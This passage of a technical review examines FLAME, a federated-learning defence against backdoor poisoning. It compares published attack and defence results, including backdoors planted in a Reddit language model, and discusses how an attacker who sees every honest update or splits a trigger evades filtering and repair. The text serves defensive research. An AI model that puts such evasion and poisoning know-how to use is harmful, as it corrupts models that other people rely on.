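Two clients' models start from the same global model, so the distance between them equals the distance between their updates. Two updates of length 1 are 0.24 apart when the angle between them is 14 degrees and 1.12 apart when it is 68 degrees. If two updates point the same way but have lengths 1 and 10, they are 9 apart. A larger angle or a much longer update therefore allows a larger change in a linear model's output.

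This supports the intuition behind the theorem, but not its wording. Sensitivity is the largest change that replacing one record can cause, so it is a property of the training procedure, not of a particular backdoored model. The link is also weaker in a deep network, where a short step in a steep direction may change many outputs while a long step in a flat direction changes none. Nguyen and colleagues therefore restrict the proof to linear models and use an experiment for deep ones.

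FLAME doesn't adjust its noise to how well filtering and clipping have worked. The noise level is λS, where the server fixes λ in advance and computes S from all clients' updates, including those it rejected. Any reduction in noise therefore has to come from choosing a small λ beforehand. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, Nguyen and colleagues attribute a small loss of accuracy to FLAME adding more noise because its filter missed poisoned models. But the noise level doesn't depend on what the filter misses, and a more likely cause is that the uneven data made the updates longer, which raised S.

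### The component test

The test of noise alone on the IoT data, with 40 malicious clients out of 100, was part of a larger experiment. Nguyen and colleagues also added the same amounts of noise after filtering, and after filtering and clipping. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise only | Filtering and noise | Filtering, clipping and noise |
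|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level of 0.10, but after filtering, a level of 0.01 was enough. FLAME's formula gives a level of 0.01 for this task when the median update length is 1.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that both filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed. The table supports this only for filtering. After filtering, the attack success rate was already zero at the lowest noise level tested, so clipping could not lower it further. It isn't clear that any noise was needed after filtering. In another test with the same numbers of clients, the filter rejected all 40 malicious models, and if it did so here, there was no backdoor left for the noise to remove. A run without noise would have shown whether any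 was needed.

Clipping did improve accuracy, which rose from 80.5% to 100% at the lowest noise level and from 66.7% to 100% at the middle one. This is hard to explain, because the server added the same amount of noise with and without clipping. Perhaps honest clients send long, erratic updates when they start from a noisy model, and clipping dampens these. The best argument for combining the steps is in the third column. With all three, the model tolerated eight times the lowest noise level without losing accuracy, which leaves room to add noise against backdoors that the filter misses.

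### Results against different attacks

Nguyen and colleagues then ran the complete defence against published attacks, using each attack's original settings:

| Attack | Dataset | Attack success without defence | Attack success with FLAME | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
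| Constrain-and-scale | IoT traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Distributed backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

The backdoors tested included 13 kinds of attack traffic from the Mirai malware on 24 types of device, 90 image backdoors and 5 trigger sentences. FLAME also stopped an attack meant to ruin the model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. Under that attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.7% without FLAME and 91.3% with it.

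Accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points under constrain-and-scale, but by 5.0 points in the edge-case test and 3.7 in the PGD test, so Nguyen and colleagues' claim that it fell by less than 0.4 points doesn't hold for all three. The undefended accuracies on CIFAR-10 range from 57% to 90% because the settings differ, so the rows don't show which attack is hardest for FLAME.

### Results against rival defences

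The comparison with other defences used only constrain-and-scale. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the rivals themselves. They include Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), an earlier method that tries to separate malicious models from benign ones, and Median, which takes the median of each parameter instead of the average. Each cell again gives attack success followed by main-task accuracy:

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | IoT traffic |
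|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% / 22.5% | 100% / 52.3% | 100% / 99.2% |
| Auror | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 26.1% | 100% / 96.6% |
| AFA | 100% / 22.4% | 0% / 91.7% | 100% / 87.4% |
| Median | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

FLAME performed more consistently across the three datasets than the other defences. FoolsGold matched it on Reddit and AFA matched it on CIFAR-10, but each failed on the other two datasets. Median stopped the attack on all three, but it lowered accuracy by 12 points on the IoT data and about 40 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack was more successful against Krum, FoolsGold and Auror than against no defence at all. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the three defences rejecting many honest updates and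 too few malicious ones.

The same effect probably explains why the naive combination of a K-means filter, a fixed clipping bound and fixed noise let the attack succeed on 51.9% of trigger inputs in CIFAR-10. This combination used ten times as much noise as FLAME would have added at the same clipping bound. With clipping and noise but no filter, the attack failed completely and accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 60.2% for the naive combination. If the two tests used similar settings, adding a bad filter made the attack more successful and reduced accuracy.

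### What other teams found

Later tests of the complete defence give different results. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a defence called CLIP-Fed and treats FLAME as the strongest existing defence on CIFAR-10. Across four attacks, the attack success rate was only 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points lower with CLIP-Fed than with FLAME.

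Dao and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. In their benchmark, FLAME did worse than plain averaging against most attacks:

| Attack | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 84.2% |
| Distributed backdoor | 37.8% | 49.6% |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 58.0% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| IBA | 100% | 100% |

A3FL, like IBA, computes its trigger to suit the current model. Against the fixed trigger, FLAME rejected 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. If it had rejected clients at random, about 15% of the rejected updates would have been malicious, because a round with any attackers in this set-up has about 1.5 of them among ten clients. FLAME's two percentages imply that it rejected roughly four clients per round, nearly all of them honest, which would raise the attackers' share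 of the updates from about 15% to about 23%.

The attack also started after the model had converged, when honest updates have little in common, and lasted 300 rounds, long enough for even a weak backdoor to build up. The comparison with plain averaging may not be entirely fair, because Dao and colleagues set the server learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one, and FLAME as published does not use one. If plain averaging ran at 0.1 and FLAME applied updates at full strength, malicious updates had more influence per round under FLAME than under plain averaging.

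In the decentralised setting, Bouchiha and colleagues rank FLAME among the two most consistent defences, but the mean attack success rate against it was still 34.1%. On CIFAR-10, IBA reached 87.4% against FLAME with even data and 88.2% with uneven data. No defence they tested kept IBA below 67.7% on that dataset, though IBA's triggers partly work even on a clean model. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photos, IBA reached only 10.0% with even data but 67.9% with uneven data.

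Some negative results come from testing only part of FLAME. Jing Xu and colleagues reported that their attack on federated graph neural networks bypassed FLAME. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu's group had implemented the clustering without clipping or noise, and later corrected the claim.

### Hammer and Anvil

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues argue that FLAME combines the wrong kinds of defence. Their argument rests on the deviation δ, the distance between the average honest and the average malicious update, which they define using expected values:

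δ = ‖ E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update] ‖

They divide defences into two types:

- **Type 1, the anvil.** The server detects outliers or limits their influence, as filtering and clipping do. This stops attacks with δ above some threshold δ₁.
- **Type 2, the hammer.** The server removes the backdoor after averaging, for example by training the model briefly on clean data. This stops attacks with δ below some threshold δ₂.

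An attacker can succeed only in the gap between δ₂ and δ₁. The conjecture is that for some pair of defences, δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁, which leaves no gap.

FLAME's classes of backdoored update differ in δ, the distance between the malicious and honest averages. If the honest average has length 1, δ is 1.12 for a malicious average of the same length at 68 degrees to it, 9 for one that points the same way but is ten times as long, and 0.24 for a stealthy one of the same length at 14 degrees. Filtering and clipping address the first two, which are large deviations, so both are anvils. Nguyen and colleagues rely on noise to handle small deviations, but Fenaux and colleagues regard it as a defence against attacks with few malicious clients. On their account, FLAME has no hammer and is exposed to small deviations from many attackers.

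The two papers also classify constrain-and-scale differently. Nguyen and colleagues call it stealthy because the attacker constrains its training to resemble honest training. Fenaux and colleagues list it among the large-deviation attacks. Both can be right, because the attacker also scales the update. An update at 14 degrees scaled up tenfold has a small angle, but its δ is about 9. The difference matters because FLAME's best results and its entire comparison with rival defences come from tests against constrain-and-scale. If the deviation was large in those tests, they are weak evidence about attacks with a small deviation. Fenaux and colleagues report no results for constrain-and-scale that could settle the question.

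### An attacker who sees every honest update

Fenaux and colleagues tested existing defences against an attacker that knows the aggregation rule and its settings and, in every round, sees all the honest updates before submitting its own. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and counted a defence as beaten when the attack success rate passed 50%.

Two malicious clients were enough to defeat FLAME, with an attack success rate of 55.6%. With 8 malicious clients, the rate was 98.3%, and main-task accuracy was still 80.1%. Of the other defences, only Huang and colleagues' Multi-Metrics withstood more malicious clients than FLAME, failing at 4. A single malicious client was enough to defeat either Krum or a fixed clipping bound.

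The hammer in these experiments is fine-tuning, which means training the finished global model a little further. The server used 2,000 clean images, equal to 4% of the training data and slightly less than one client's share. Fenaux and colleagues adapted an existing method with a special schedule of learning rates. It often destroyed the federated model's weights at first, so they added a limit on the length of each gradient. On its own, fine-tuning fell to one malicious client. Combined with an anvil, it did much better. With 8 malicious clients, the results were:

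| Defence | Attack success alone | Attack success with fine-tuning | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 98.3% | 13.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 26.9% | 79.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 99.3% | 35.5% | 78.6% | 79.6% |

Not every pair worked. With a fixed clipping bound and fine-tuning, 4 malicious clients were enough for a success rate of 67.9%.

FLAME with fine-tuning had the lowest attack success rate, 13.7%, and also the lowest accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues call all three combinations undefeated, which means only that the attack success rate stayed below 50%. Simpler attacks on FLAME with fine-tuning, such as model replacement and the distributed backdoor, reached between 3% and 4%, so some of the backdoor probably remained at 13.7%.

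The pattern held in two further settings. With uneven CIFAR-10 data, FLAME alone failed against 4 malicious clients. Adding fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate to 12.6% even with 8 malicious clients, and the model's accuracy was 70.1%. On the MNIST digits, FLAME alone did not fail until there were 8 malicious clients. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a simple task and a small network make a backdoor harder to hide.

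### How realistic the attacker and the clean data are

In ordinary federated learning, honest clients send their updates only to the server, so an attacker would have to break into the server or its connections to read them. Fenaux and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read them because, as in cryptography, a defence that withstands a powerful attacker will also withstand weaker ones. But FLAME's failure against this attacker doesn't show that one with ordinary knowledge could beat it with 2 clients out of 20.

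A real attacker might still know a good deal. It can train honest models on its own data to estimate what other clients will send, which works best when clients have similar data. In the decentralised variant that Bouchiha and colleagues study, clients receive their neighbours' models directly, so an attacker would normally see some honest ones. Attackers also don't always need full information. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, attackers who knew neither the defence nor the other clients still reached 84.2% against FLAME with a fixed trigger.

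The clean dataset is a more practical obstacle. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that it could come from one trusted client, public data or volunteers. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning, and Nguyen and colleagues criticise FLTrust for needing such data. A group of hospitals could probably agree on a trusted member to supply the data, but a phone keyboard would need text from volunteers who write like its other users, because Fenaux and colleagues assume that the clean data has the same distribution as the training data.

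Their theory also leaves out the direction of a change, which affects how well fine-tuning works. The deviation δ measures only size, but clean training removes a change much faster in some directions than in others. Backdoors on rare inputs may well survive fine-tuning, since a small clean dataset is unlikely to contain those inputs. Fenaux and colleagues report no test with rare inputs, but they did test Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last, and it reached only 3.2% against FLAME with fine-tuning.

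They also did not design an attack specifically for the combined defence. They argue that the best attack on the anvil is also the best attack on the pair, because it has the largest deviation that can pass. This assumes that a larger deviation always survives fine-tuning better. An attacker could instead look for a smaller change that clean training barely affects. The three undefeated combinations support the conjecture but don't prove it.

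Lian and colleagues found a related problem with Neural Cleanse, another method for repairing a finished model, which reconstructs likely triggers. After the repair, the attack success rate was 23.0 points higher when attackers had split the trigger and placed its pieces in the corners of the image than when they had used the whole trigger. They also point out that a repair may remove the complete trigger but leave individual pieces working, so tests should include the pieces.

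### Running the defence on encrypted updates

The private version of FLAME by Nguyen and colleagues uses secure multi-party computation between two servers. Each client splits every parameter into two random-looking numbers that add up to the parameter, and sends one to each server. The servers then run FLAME together without either seeing an update. This keeps the updates private only if the servers don't combine their numbers to uncover them.

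Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with a simpler algorithm, DBSCAN, because building HDBSCAN's tree of shortest links takes a lot of computation under encryption. This hardly affected the results, and on CIFAR-10 DBSCAN even rejected all the malicious models. But the private version took up to about a thousand times as long as the ordinary one. With 100 clients and the 20-million-parameter Reddit model, one round took the servers about six hours, so a thousand rounds would take more than eight months. Nguyen and colleagues consider the time per round acceptable because phones are often offline and the servers have to wait for them anyway.

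Yordanov measured where the time goes, using two computing parties and a protocol that also protects against a party that cheats. These are the results for updates with 100,000 parameters, on one laptop:

| Clients | Total time | Comparing directions | Measuring lengths, clipping and noising | Data sent | Share of data for comparing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.7 s | 385 MB | 83% |
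| 30 | 24.3 s | 14.8 s | 1.7 s | 3,054 MB | 94% |
| 50 | 55.0 s | 41.1 s | 2.7 s | 8,289 MB | 97% |

Preparing the random numbers for the noise, which the parties can do in advance, took about 2.5 more seconds in each case. Most of the remaining time went into receiving the clients' inputs.

Comparing directions takes a lot of computation because the work grows with the square of the number of clients. Five times as many clients needed 25 times as much data for this step. Clipping processes each client's update only once, and noising is applied only to the average. If the same growth continued up to 100 clients and 20 million parameters, comparing directions would take about nine hours per round on this laptop and need about 6.4 terabytes of data. The estimate is rough, but the time is close to what Nguyen and colleagues measured with different hardware and software.

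Yordanov also tried a version that reveals the lengths of the updates and the angles between them, so the later steps need less computation. With 50 clients, it saved only two seconds out of 55, because the parties still had to calculate the angles privately. He concludes that the saving isn't worth the lost privacy, since the lengths and angles reveal how the clients' updates are positioned relative to one another.

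*MUDGUARD* (2022) makes the comparison itself cheaper by keeping only the sign of each entry in an update. Every update then consists of p entries that are either +1 or −1, so all updates have the same length, and the cosine between two of them is

1 − 2h/p

where h is the number of entries whose signs differ. Computers can find differing signs with a very simple operation on bits, which avoids the expensive multiplications. The drawback is that a tiny random change counts as much as a large deliberate one, so many unimportant parameters could hide a backdoor that sits in a few. The number of pairs also stays the same, and Yordanov notes that distance calculations still account for most of *MUDGUARD*'s cost.

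He suggests comparing only some pairs of clients or only selected layers. FedSurrogate already compares just five layers, but it picks them by measuring how much clients disagree in every layer, which would take a lot of computation under encryption. Fine-tuning would add almost no private computation. Every client receives the finished global model anyway, so the server can train it openly.
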